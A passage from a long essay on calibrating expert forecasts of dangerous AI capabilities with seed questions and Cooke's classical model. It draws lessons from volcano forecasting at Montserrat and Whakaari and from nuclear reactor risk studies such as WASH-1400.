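The organisers would need a long record to discover that, and with ten seed questions they have to use the numbers as given. In that situation, Cooke is right to put calibration first. For yes-or-no questions, which have no ranges to check, the Brier score is still the more natural choice.

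Recent work suggests that the exact scoring rule isn't crucial. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) tested a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities, on 6,761 forecasts. Pooled forecasts weighted by this score were competitive with the classical model's on calibration and percentage error. The score penalized experts less for consistently guessing too high or too low, which would be a drawback if everyone at a company underrates its models.

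### Seed questions for AI lab researchers

Testing AI lab researchers with seed questions is still only a proposal, since Anthropic's published accounts of its staff surveys don't mention them. In the closest attempt so far, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used seed questions to weight the answers of several language models. The weights helped most when the group included unreliable models, and simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong.

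Colson and Cooke recommend seed questions from the experts' own field that closely resemble the target questions. They advise against general-knowledge questions, because experts answer these no better than other people do, and doing well on them doesn't predict good answers in the expert's field. Asking an AI researcher for a well-known model's score on a famous benchmark would have a similar problem, since it would mostly test memory. Better sources of seed questions include unpublished data, forthcoming reports and new analyses of existing records.

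AI companies have plenty of all three. Possible seeds include:

| Proposed seed question | Who knows the answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What percentage of the internal hacking test did the latest unreported model version solve? | The testing team | Other staff may have seen the result |
| Of 20 tasks that no earlier model had solved, how many did this version solve? | The testing team | The answer may often be zero |
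| In a finished biology uplift trial, what percentage of the group without AI completed the task? | The trial's organisers | It tests knowledge of students more than of models |
| How many hours did the median engineer take on a new set of research tasks? | The team that hired the engineers | The engineers may be unlike the company's own staff |
| What score will an outside evaluator report for the model in three weeks? | Nobody yet | The report may be late |
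| In 200 randomly chosen coding sessions last month, how often did staff discard the AI's work? | Nobody until the organisers count | People may disagree about what counts as discarding |

A question about an unreported model version makes a good seed because the test is already finished, so the organisers can score the answers the same day. This would suit a company with only a few days to judge a new model. A version that the company finished but decided not to release would also work, provided that few people saw its results.

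Human baselines matter because uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use a model. A researcher may accurately forecast the success rate of students who use the model but still misjudge the uplift by assuming that students without it would nearly always fail. Asking about the group without AI would reveal this mistake before anyone relied on the researcher's answer.

Test questions whose answers are due within weeks are most like the target questions, because the researchers have to predict something that hasn't happened. The Great Lakes study used the same approach with government statistics. Before seeing anyone's answers, the organisers should set a cutoff date, after which they will calculate the weights from whatever results are available.

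### Leaked answers

Researchers who already know an answer can give a narrow range around it and score well on both calibration and information. Suppose Hazel had seen the results of four of the six seeds she got wrong, two below her ranges and two above. She could have changed her counts from 3, 2, 2 and 3 to 1, 4, 4 and 1, which would have raised her calibration score from 0.0018 to 0.83. The organisers would then give her a lot of weight, even though she is still overconfident on questions whose answers she hasn't seen.

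Answers are especially likely to leak at AI companies because staff share dashboards and discuss results over lunch. The organisers can restrict access to the results until everyone has answered, and check who opened the files containing them. They should also ask each researcher which answers they had already seen or heard, and not penalise anyone for disclosing this.

Dropping leaked seeds for one person also makes it easier for that person to get a high calibration score. If Hazel had skipped one of her ten seeds, one that fell above her range, her score would have risen from 0.0018 to about 0.0085. The standard software for the classical model corrects for this by scoring everyone as if they had answered only as many seeds as the person who answered the fewest.

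The best-informed researchers are harder to test because they already know the most answers. Members of the testing team can't be tested on their own results, yet they may be the best people to ask about the model. The organisers should not exclude them for this reason, and could instead give them seed questions drawn from other teams' work or from records that nobody has counted yet.

### Too few seeds, or too many alike

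A test with ten seed questions may not reveal serious overconfidence. Cooke considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With five seed questions, this expert has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one. With ten, that chance is 14%, and the overconfident expert still has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05.

Critics want far more seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. A researcher answering ten seed questions a quarter would need almost 39 years to make that many. Cooke agrees that ten seed questions reveal only large differences, but says that such differences are usually present. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration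 score was on average 890,000 times the worst's. A short test can therefore identify the worst performers, but the critics are right to distrust finer rankings.

Adding seeds helps less if they are similar. Suppose all ten seeds concern one new model that turns out to be much better than expected. Even for a normally well-calibrated researcher, eight true values might fall between the median and the 95% quantile, and two above it. That single surprise would give the researcher a calibration score of 0.002, about as low as Hazel's. The jump in OpenAI's hacking scores in 2025 shows how large such a surprise can be.

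Calleo estimates that in three studies, on political violence, conflict, and oil and growth, 18 to 21 related seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these figures depend heavily on how one models the relationships. He also calculates that if the errors on every pair of seed questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions gives more information than about 15 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven.

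Ten seeds about different things are therefore better than 30 benchmark scores for the same model. The organisers could draw seeds from several model versions, human baselines, staff records and tests in different fields. They could also add each quarter's resolved forecasts to the researcher's record, which would give 40 seeds after a year. Few researchers would object to ten questions every three months, but answering 40 at once would take up much of a day.

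The same problem may make the classical model's past results look better than they should. When organisers split similar seeds at random, the same surprise may affect both the seeds that set the weights and the seeds that test them. An expert who happened to guess right about it will look good on both. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds together when splitting them. For AI, that would mean setting the weights with questions about some AI models and testing them with questions about others.

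### From test scores to first-of-a-kind events

Forecasting next week's test result is easier than forecasting whether a model will automate AI research within a year. Nane and Cooke found that forecasting scores varied more between questions than between experts, which is a strong reason not to judge experts on easy questions. A researcher may know from experience that models' test scores rarely change by more than five points between versions, yet have no idea how a new training method will change them.

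The organisers can make the seed questions harder by asking about results further ahead and about tasks that no earlier model could do. They can also check whether calibration is worse for more distant results. If a researcher's 90% ranges contain 88% of results due within a month but only 60% of those due in six months, the organisers should distrust that researcher's ranges for next year. Measuring such a difference would take dozens of resolved forecasts, so they may have to measure it across the whole panel rather than for each researcher.

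There is good evidence that some experts consistently do better than others on questions of the same kind. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If good scores came only from luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. The real panels differed on several measures, including the best expert's performance, and the probability of such differences arising by chance was about one in a million or less.

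It's much less clear whether the skill carries over to unprecedented events. In most studies nobody learns the answers to the target questions, so almost all of the evidence compares experts' performance on one set of seed questions with their performance on another. Calibration on general-knowledge questions is a poor guide to calibration on expert ones, so it doesn't automatically carry over between subjects. A researcher who predicts virology exam scores well hasn't shown any skill at predicting whether a terrorist could spread a virus.

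A seed test also can't show that someone will be candid. A researcher has little reason to skew an estimate of last week's test score, but may have a strong reason to skew one when the answer to the target question could delay a product launch.

For now, seed questions seem most useful for detecting severe overconfidence about measurable capabilities. The organisers could show researchers like Hazel how often their ranges missed and let them answer the target questions again. They should also make sure the group discusses what low scorers have seen, even if those people's forecasts get no weight, because the only person who has watched a model break into a hardened browser may be badly calibrated.

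Many of AI companies' target questions resolve within months, so the companies could learn more than volcanologists or ecologists usually can about whether experts who do well on seed questions also do well on target questions. A company could keep every researcher's answers to both sets, including those of researchers who got no weight in the combined forecast, and compare each researcher's accuracy on the two sets after a year or two.

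## Overconfidence and forecast accuracy in volcanology

During a long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, volcanologists gave probabilities for dangerous events and later scored them against what happened. At Whakaari (White Island) in New Zealand, volcanologists estimated the chance of an eruption a week before one killed 22 people.

Volcanologists are in a similar position to AI lab researchers. A volcano rarely erupts, so there are few past cases to learn from, and the observatory's own scientists see the latest gas and earthquake measurements first. Officials may have only days to act, and missed eruptions and needless evacuations both do serious harm. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated about 70,000 people for months from the area around an active volcano, but the large eruption they feared never came.

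Experts met in Bristol in 2007 to reassess the evidence from the 1976 volcanic crisis in Guadeloupe. *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis of the 1976 Guadeloupe volcanic crisis* reports that the warning signs were generally weak evidence of what was happening inside the volcano, and that the experts gave wide ranges. A scientist who had given officials a narrow range in 1976 would probably have been overconfident.

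### Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995, when about 12,000 people lived on the island. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) reports that the eruption led to the evacuation of about 60% of the island and had cost over $1 billion by 2001. In June 1997 a fast-moving flow of hot gas and rock killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone.

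A panel of scientists carried out the first full risk assessment that December, and a committee appointed by the UK government took over in 2003. Aspinall and Wadge, who both took part, review the work in *Risk assessment case history* (2015). The committee usually met every six months to study the local observatory's data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes. The experts then gave probabilities, with ranges, for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large collapse of the lava dome within the next year.

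The committee weighted and combined the experts' answers using Cooke's classical model, then ran simulations with the results and census data to estimate each resident's chance of being killed by the volcano within a year. It treated every assessment as out of date as soon as a significant event occurred.

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a better Brier score than a baseline. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 83% had a positive score against an "uninformed" baseline.

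The experts evidently knew something, but how impressive this is depends on the baseline probabilities, which Aspinall and Wadge don't specify. If the baseline was 50% for every event, a forecaster could beat it just by giving 10% to rare events that then didn't happen.

The share of forecasts that beat a baseline can also be misleading. Suppose 17 of 100 events happen. Someone who forecasts 1% every time beats a constant forecast of 20% on the 83 events that don't happen, but has a worse Brier score overall (0.167 against 0.142). The committee's average skill score would have been more informative.

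It is also unclear whether the experts were overconfident, because Aspinall and Wadge don't report how often the true answers to the seed questions fell inside the experts' ranges. They do say that no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size or intensity. That is reassuring, though it could be true simply because the scenarios were broad.

By the time of the review, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Aspinall and Wadge believe that access restrictions prevented deaths when several later flows travelled further towards populated areas. But they acknowledge that few, if any, decisions to move the zone boundaries can be traced to specific advice from the committee, because the authorities never formally explained their reasoning to it. The forecasts may well have saved lives, but the record doesn't show how many.

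### Whakaari before the 2019 eruption

GNS Science, the government institute that monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, has estimated eruption probabilities for Whakaari since early 2013. Its monitoring service, GeoNet (2019), describes the estimates as part of internal health and safety procedures. Members of the monitoring team gave separate probabilities, usually after voting on the volcano's public alert level. Unlike the Montserrat committee, GNS weighted their probabilities equally.

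On 2 December 2019, the team put the chance of an eruption reaching beyond the vent area within four weeks at 8% to 14%. The range ran from the team's median answer to the 84th percentile, so half of the team had given about 8% or less, and about one in six had given more than 14%. A reader could mistake this for an uncertainty range centred on 11%.

Whakaari had erupted six times in almost nine years, which is an average chance of about 5% in any four weeks. Without two small eruptions in October 2013, which the team's question probably excluded, the average was 3.4%. So the median expert thought an eruption was more than twice as likely as usual.

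The volcano erupted on 9 December, but that does not make the forecast wrong. A 14% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.74, an 8% forecast 0.85 and a constant 5% forecast 0.90 (lower is better), so the team did somewhat better than the historical average. One eruption is far too little evidence to show whether the team's probabilities were well calibrated.

A clearer problem is that the forecast was a week old. Earthquake energy and geyser activity rose sharply on the evening of 8 December. 1News' *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption* (2023) reports that the monitoring team met the next day and voted to keep the alert level at two out of five. The team had not made a new probability estimate since 2 December.

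An automated model that uses only seismic data could have detected the increased risk sooner. Its developers trained it on earlier eruptions and tested it on the 2019 one. From about 16 hours before that eruption, the model's estimate was an 8% chance of an eruption within 48 hours, while the team's forecast of 2 December is equivalent to only 0.6% to 1.1% per 48 hours. However, the developers already knew about the eruption when they designed the model, and an earlier version had raised three false alarms in 18 months of live testing.

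Earth Sciences New Zealand's *New tool can forecast eruptions when volcano data goes offline* describes a newer model for Whakaari meant to inform experts' assessments. Experts could at least use a model that updates every few minutes to decide when to reconsider their own probabilities.

### A probability for staff and reassurance for tourists

GNS used its probabilities to decide where its own staff could work. Staff had to stay more than 520 metres from the vent unless they had special permission, according to 1News. Tour groups walked to the edge of the crater lake, and a webcam showed people near the crater's edge minutes before the eruption.

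RNZ's *Whakaari trial* (2023) reports that GNS's principal scientist, Gill Jolly, told a court that the institute had put the chance of an eruption within 28 days at one in seven, the top of its range. She said the risk was within GNS's limits for its staff and confirmed that GNS had not told tour operators the figure.

The operators had GNS's written bulletins and the alert level, which describes a volcano's current activity, not the chance of an eruption. Moore's (2025) High Court judgment in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* quotes several of the bulletins. In the 3 December bulletin, GNS warned that eruptions might be more likely than normal, but also said that activity did "not pose a direct hazard to visitors" while it stayed on the far side of the lake.

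Tourism Ticker reported that White Island Tours told the inquest in 2026 it had taken this bulletin as reassurance that its tours could continue. Tim Barrow, a former director and chief pilot of another operator, said "we got that wrong" about that company's reliance on the alert levels.

GNS's spoken advice had been even more reassuring. When the alert level rose on 18 November, a GNS volcanologist told an emergency official that there was "no higher risk for people visiting the Island". Yet the team's estimate of the daily chance of an eruption roughly tripled between 29 October and 2 December. The contradiction would have been easier to notice if GNS had published its probabilities.

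The operators could also have used the probabilities to calculate their own risk. According to SunLive, the volcanologist Stephen Sparks told the trial that an annual eruption chance of about 30% was reasonable, and that tour groups were on the island for about 1,350 of the year's 8,736 hours. Together these figures give almost a 5% chance each year of an eruption while a group is there (0.30 × 1,350/8,736). GNS's range for December gives a chance of 1.2% to 2.2% over four weeks.

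Even with these figures, it was unclear who should have stopped the tours. Jolly said GNS had "no power" to do so (RNZ, 2023). After a 2016 eruption, an official at WorkSafe, the safety regulator, wrote that the agency could not practicably use its legal tools to stop tours if a third party judged the volcano less safe. The official added that GNS keeping its workers away did not necessarily mean the island was unsafe for tourists.

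A later review found that WorkSafe had also failed to ensure that the auditors who approved White Island Tours had expertise in volcanoes. By contrast, when GNS raised Mount Ruapehu's alert level to two, the same level as White Island's, the Department of Conservation had the authority to restrict access and quickly did so, as The Conversation pointed out.

Thomas (2024), in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited*, fined GNS $54,000 in a case about the helicopter pilots who flew its staff to the island. The courts did not rule that GNS's forecast was wrong. In its *Whakaari update*, GNS Science accepts that it should have exchanged risk information with helicopter operators in a more structured way, and notes that the charge was unrelated to the events of 9 December.

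### Forecasts that were probably too high

After the eruption, GNS Science published new eruption probabilities, at first for 24-hour periods while emergency services searched the island. *Latest calculations show “medium likelihood” of Whakaari/White Island eruption* (GNS Science, 2019) gives the first, and *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption* (Deligne, 2019) gives the next day's. By 6 January, the daily chance of an eruption was still about five times as high as in early December (Deligne, 2020).

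| Date of estimate | Chance of an eruption within 24 hours | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2019 | 0.1% to 0.2% | No eruption that day |
| 2 December 2019 | 0.3% to 0.5%, converted from four weeks | Eruption a week later |
| 11 December 2019 | 40% to 60% | No further eruption |
| 12 December 2019 | 50% to 60% | No further eruption |
| 15 December 2019 | 30% to 45% | No further eruption |

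If the lower figures for 11, 12 and 15 December were right, the chance of no further eruption on those three days was 21% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). With the upper figures, it was 9%. The experts may have been too pessimistic, but three days in the same crisis are weak evidence. They also had good reason to worry, because they thought magma was releasing gas at a shallow depth. Observers confirmed lava in the vent the following month.

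An earlier exercise suggests the same. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* describes a model of the Whakaari volcano for which 11 volcanologists, nine of them from the monitoring team, estimated 120 conditional probabilities in December 2015. The monthly eruption probabilities seemed higher than the actual frequency of eruptions, possibly because people find small probabilities hard to estimate.

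GNS may also have overestimated how deadly an eruption would be. It gave anyone caught in a surge of hot gas and rock a 95% chance of dying. In 2019 such a surge covered the crater floor in less than a minute, and 22 of the 47 people on the island died. Some of the survivors may have escaped its full force, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

At Whakaari, the public messages before the eruption were too reassuring even though the experts' private probabilities tended to be too high, so better calibration would not have fixed the messages.

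### What AI companies can copy, and what they cannot

AI companies could easily copy the volcanologists' practice of making repeated short-term forecasts. If a company asked its researchers ten questions a month, each about an outcome that would be known within four weeks, then after a year it would have more scored forecasts than the Montserrat review had, though many would be about the same AI models.

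The company should also keep the questions the same for as long as possible. The Montserrat committee kept its method unchanged from 1997 so that people could compare successive assessments. Anthropic asked about different kinds of replacement in its Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 surveys, which makes it harder to tell how its researchers' views changed.

Whakaari shows why the organisers should decide in advance which events require a new estimate. For an AI company, these could include an unexpected jump in an internal test score or a model's first successful attack on a hardened system. Otherwise, staff might meet to discuss new evidence while executives still rely on last week's probability.

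Converting a forecast to a shorter period is riskier for AI. GNS's daily figures assume that an eruption is equally likely on each of the 28 days. If *p* is the chance over four weeks, the daily chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/28).

This turns 14% into about 0.5% a day. But a dangerous capability often arrives with a new model. If a company expects to finish training one in the fourth week, nearly all of the 14% may fall in that week, and a daily average would be badly misleading.

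Volcanologists can also start from a historical base rate, such as Whakaari's six eruptions in nine years. No such record exists for the first model to automate AI research. The nearest substitute is how often the company's past models beat expectations on tests.

The most important difference from volcanology is that AI lab researchers may be forecasting their own managers' decisions. Their company decides when to train its next model, how thoroughly to test it and whether to declare that the model has crossed a capability threshold, whereas volcanologists' employers cannot influence whether a volcano erupts.

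Volcanologists are not fully independent either. GNS had served as technical adviser to White Island Tours, and it could visit Whakaari only with permission from the company that leased the island. After WorkSafe brought charges over the eruption, the leaseholder withdrew its permission, so GNS could no longer maintain its instruments there. Outside evaluators who rely on an AI company for access to its models could lose that access in the same way.

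## Overconfidence in nuclear risk assessment

In the early 1970s, reactor-safety analysts had to estimate the probability that the core of a large commercial reactor would melt, which had never happened. Unlike the volcanologists at Whakaari, they had no past events to start from.

### The Reactor Safety Study

As Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a major accident was and how much harm it would do. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called by its report number, WASH-1400.

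Rasmussen's team split accidents into steps. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That sequence leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years.

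Some failure rates came from reactors and others from similar equipment in other industries. Where data were lacking, engineers estimated the probabilities of individual steps, but nobody directly estimated the chance of a core melt. The probabilities of the different routes to a melt added up to about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

### The Lewis review

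In 1977 the commission appointed a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain its range was too narrow.

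One calculation in Rasmussen's study particularly annoyed Lewis and colleagues. It estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail, given that a single rod fails one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, it is one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) and got one in a billion. A simple average would have given one in two million, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". Because the data were so poor, they preferred to give only a range and carry it through the rest of the calculation.

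Experience also suggested that the study was too optimistic about shutdown systems. During a test at a German plant, operators found one that didn't work. From that single failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues estimated that a shutdown system would fail about once in every 17,000 times it was needed, four to five times as often as the study had estimated.

Too narrow a range can make the risk itself look smaller. The 1 in 20,000 was a median, but the expected number of accidents across 100 reactors depends on the mean. The study assumed that the uncertainty followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values that pulls the mean above the median. If a factor of five either way covers the middle 90% of that curve, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the factor should have been 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median.

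Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert judgement in itself. They pointed out that the final odds on a horse race are also opinions, and that they match the results remarkably well over time. But people who bet on horses see thousands of results. The group was more worried about events that nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting, and wanted extra caution wherever a risk assessment's results depended on such events. Many questions about dangerous capabilities also concern events that nobody has experienced.

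In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), however, argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and at worst had understated it by less than a factor of four.

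### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped.

WASH-1400 had covered this kind of accident in general. It found that small leaks, human errors and disturbances such as a pump stopping added significantly to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. But Rasmussen's team examined only two reactors in detail, neither of Three Mile Island's design. Its analysis of human error also focused mainly on people failing to act, and much less on operators turning down a working safety system.

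The Lewis group disagreed about how much the study might have missed. Some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others thought that unknown types of accident would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, partly because such accidents would probably have produced warning signs by then.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a similar failure had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling before they found the problem. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

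### Formal panels and seed questions

The commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Reviewers criticised the informal use of experts in its 1987 draft, so the team set up formal panels for the final version, published in 1990. The experts received training in probability and discussed the evidence, and then interviewers questioned each of them separately. The team averaged their answers with equal weights. It also recorded their reasoning so reviewers could trace an estimate to its source, which Lewis and colleagues had found very difficult with WASH-1400. But it did not use seed questions to check or weight the experts, so it had little evidence that their ranges were wide enough.

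In the 1990s the commission and the European Union ran joint studies that did include seed questions. Experts estimated how radioactive material would spread after an accident, get into food and harm people. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives the calibration scores for seven panels (higher is better).

| Panel | Experts | Seed questions | Score with equal weights | Score with performance weights |
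| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Settling from dry air | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Washing out in rain | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Transfer through animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Doses inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Transfer through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The performance-weighted scores are inflated because they are calculated on the same seed questions that set the weights. The equally weighted scores don't have this problem, and three of the seven were 0.001 or lower. These experts had received more intensive training than those in any other study in the database.

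Besides the problem with their ranges, the experts mostly erred in the same direction on material settling from dry air, and averaging can't correct a shared error. Of the 14 true values, 13 were above the equally weighted pool's median. If each value had independently had an even chance of falling on either side, 13 or more would be above the median less than one time in 1,000.

All the experts did badly on the soil questions. Cooke and Goossens found no satisfactory explanation and blamed the small panel and bad luck. The 31 seed questions may also have been so similar that one misunderstanding caused errors in many answers.

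The sponsors nevertheless chose equal weights because they wanted the groups on each panel to have an equal say. An AI company could balance a panel between its safety and product teams in the same way, but this balance would not make the panel accurate.

The studies also showed that some quantities are hard for even the best-placed experts to judge. The institutes that had built the models of how radioactive material moves through soil, plants and animals could not supply anyone who could give ranges for the models' coefficients. Experts could give ranges for the results the models predicted, and analysts worked backwards from those to estimate the coefficients. AI researchers may have similar trouble with the exponent in Redwood's formula for research speed-ups, and would probably do better at forecasting something they can measure.

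### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute separately used expert panels to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the central and eastern US. Livermore's mean estimates were much higher than the institute's at many sites, partly because extreme answers from a few experts pulled up the mean. The two groups' medians were closer.

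Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert.

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which Robert Budnitz of the Lewis group chaired, concluded in 1997 that the studies differed mostly because of how they used their experts. For the most important studies, it recommended a process in which experts argue for particular models and evaluators then weigh all of the models. They aim for a distribution that represents what informed specialists across the field would believe. Peer reviewers follow the work from the start. The committee defined four levels of effort, from a small team reviewing the literature to a large panel with several workshops.

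This approach can give an outlier very little weight. Cooke and Goossens quote the committee's example of giving one of five experts a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 because that expert's view is rare in the wider field. In the earthquake example, this would cut the average to about 1 in 50,000. Such a low weight is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the field believes, but the outlier may know something the others don't, so the organisers should look at the outlier's evidence before reducing the weight.

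*Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes seven specialists who judged five groundwater models for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear-waste site in Nevada. Even after training on overconfidence and other biases and discussing the models together, they disagreed sharply about which models were plausible.

### How narrow the experts' ranges were

*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 of experts' 90% ranges from the seeded studies that Cooke and others had collected, on nuclear safety and many other subjects. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts in the same study and between questions, though much of the difference between questions may have been luck. Lin and Bier concluded that the differences between experts were a good reason to give them different weights.

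In *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, Lin and Wang (2009) measured how far the true values were from the middle of the ranges given by 203 experts on 27 panels. On average, the ranges were only 0.54 times as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that narrow would contain the true value about 63% of the time.

Nuclear experts varied a lot in how overconfident they were. The panel on radioactivity in animals gave ranges of about the right width, while the panels on soil and early health effects were among the eight most overconfident on both of Lin and Wang's measures. The Montserrat volcano panel came ninth or tenth, which suggests its members were overconfident too, although the panel had only eight seed questions.

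Lin and Wang were much more doubtful than Lin and Bier about using seed questions to find better experts. On their measure, differences between experts explained only 13% of the variation within panels, and most of the rest looked like luck. Luck tends to average out over several questions, so Lin and Wang's figures imply that with ten independent seed questions, about 60% of the variation in experts' average scores would come from real differences between them. That is enough to make testing worthwhile, but not enough to separate experts with similar scores.

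### Predictions and the record up to Fukushima

By March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years. Major accidents had melted or destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima.

| What one counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Events expected at 1 in 20,000 |
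| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damaged cores, worldwide | 5 | 14,400 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.7 |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 14,400 | 1 in 4,800 | 0.7 |
| Accidents, US only | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 | 0.2 |

These figures suggest the assessors were overconfident. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%. Some later estimates were even lower. NUREG-1150 put the yearly chance of core damage from failures inside the plant at about 1 in 220,000 for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water reactor of the same general type as those at Fukushima.

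However, the comparison mixes different kinds of reactor. WASH-1400 covered American light-water reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a dangerous instability and no full containment building. Without Chernobyl, the chance of at least as many accidents as actually happened rises to about one in six, and it is about the same for the US record alone. Even among the five American plants in NUREG-1150, the estimates ran from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 3,000, so no single figure describes every reactor.

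The comparison also spans different eras and depends on which accidents count. Many plants became safer after Three Mile Island, so a prediction from 1975 doesn't describe the reactors of 2011. The count would rise if it included reactors in which only some of the fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, and would exclude Three Mile Island if it covered only large releases of radioactivity.

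*WASH-1400* (1981), an early comparison of the WASH-1400 study with operating experience, cites the industry's view that the study's ranges were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so. The later record doesn't settle the matter, because one accident in 4,800 reactor-years is just inside the study's range, while one damaged core in 2,900 is outside it. The seed questions are better evidence of overconfidence because they provide thousands of ranges to check instead of three accidents.

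Estimates of the chance of nuclear war are even harder to check, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar, security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29% on average. No attack happened, but that is weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than ten million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. Organisers can test such people on other security questions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), for example, analyses over 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials. But no question with a known answer closely resembles nuclear war, so a good score would be little help in deciding between 5% and 1%.

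### Missing scenarios

Analysts had long known that a loss of all AC power, the condition that melted the cores at Fukushima, could damage a reactor core. NUREG-1150 had found that it was the largest contributor to the risk of core damage from internal failures at Peach Bottom. But risk studies usually considered one reactor at a time, and Fukushima's defences were inadequate against a tsunami that disabled the backup power of several reactors at once.

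In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant was designed to withstand only 5.7 metres. Managers asked for more study and had not raised the defences when the tsunami struck in 2011.

Wider uncertainty ranges would have done little to correct an analysis that left out the tsunami. Suppose a study of internal failures gives a median core-melt probability of 1 in 20,000 a year. Widening its uncertainty from a factor of five to a factor of ten raises the mean by about 65%. If a tsunami large enough to melt the core occurs on average once in 1,000 years, including it raises the original mean more than thirteenfold.

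Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 asked only about replacing a researcher, which left a similar gap that better-calibrated answers would not have filled.

Before asking for any probabilities, organisers should therefore have each researcher privately list the ways a model could become dangerous. The final questions should include "some other way" as an option with its own probability. A log of surprises from testing would help researchers judge that probability. If nobody had listed five of last year's 20 most serious surprises, it would be hard to defend giving unlisted ways only 1% of next year's risk.

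## How accurate insiders and outsiders have been about AI

AI models reach new milestones every few months, so dozens of AI forecasts can now be scored. Nearly all of them come from outsiders. The public record for insiders is mostly statements by chief executives, not by the researchers a company would put on its panel.

### Forecasts of AI progress

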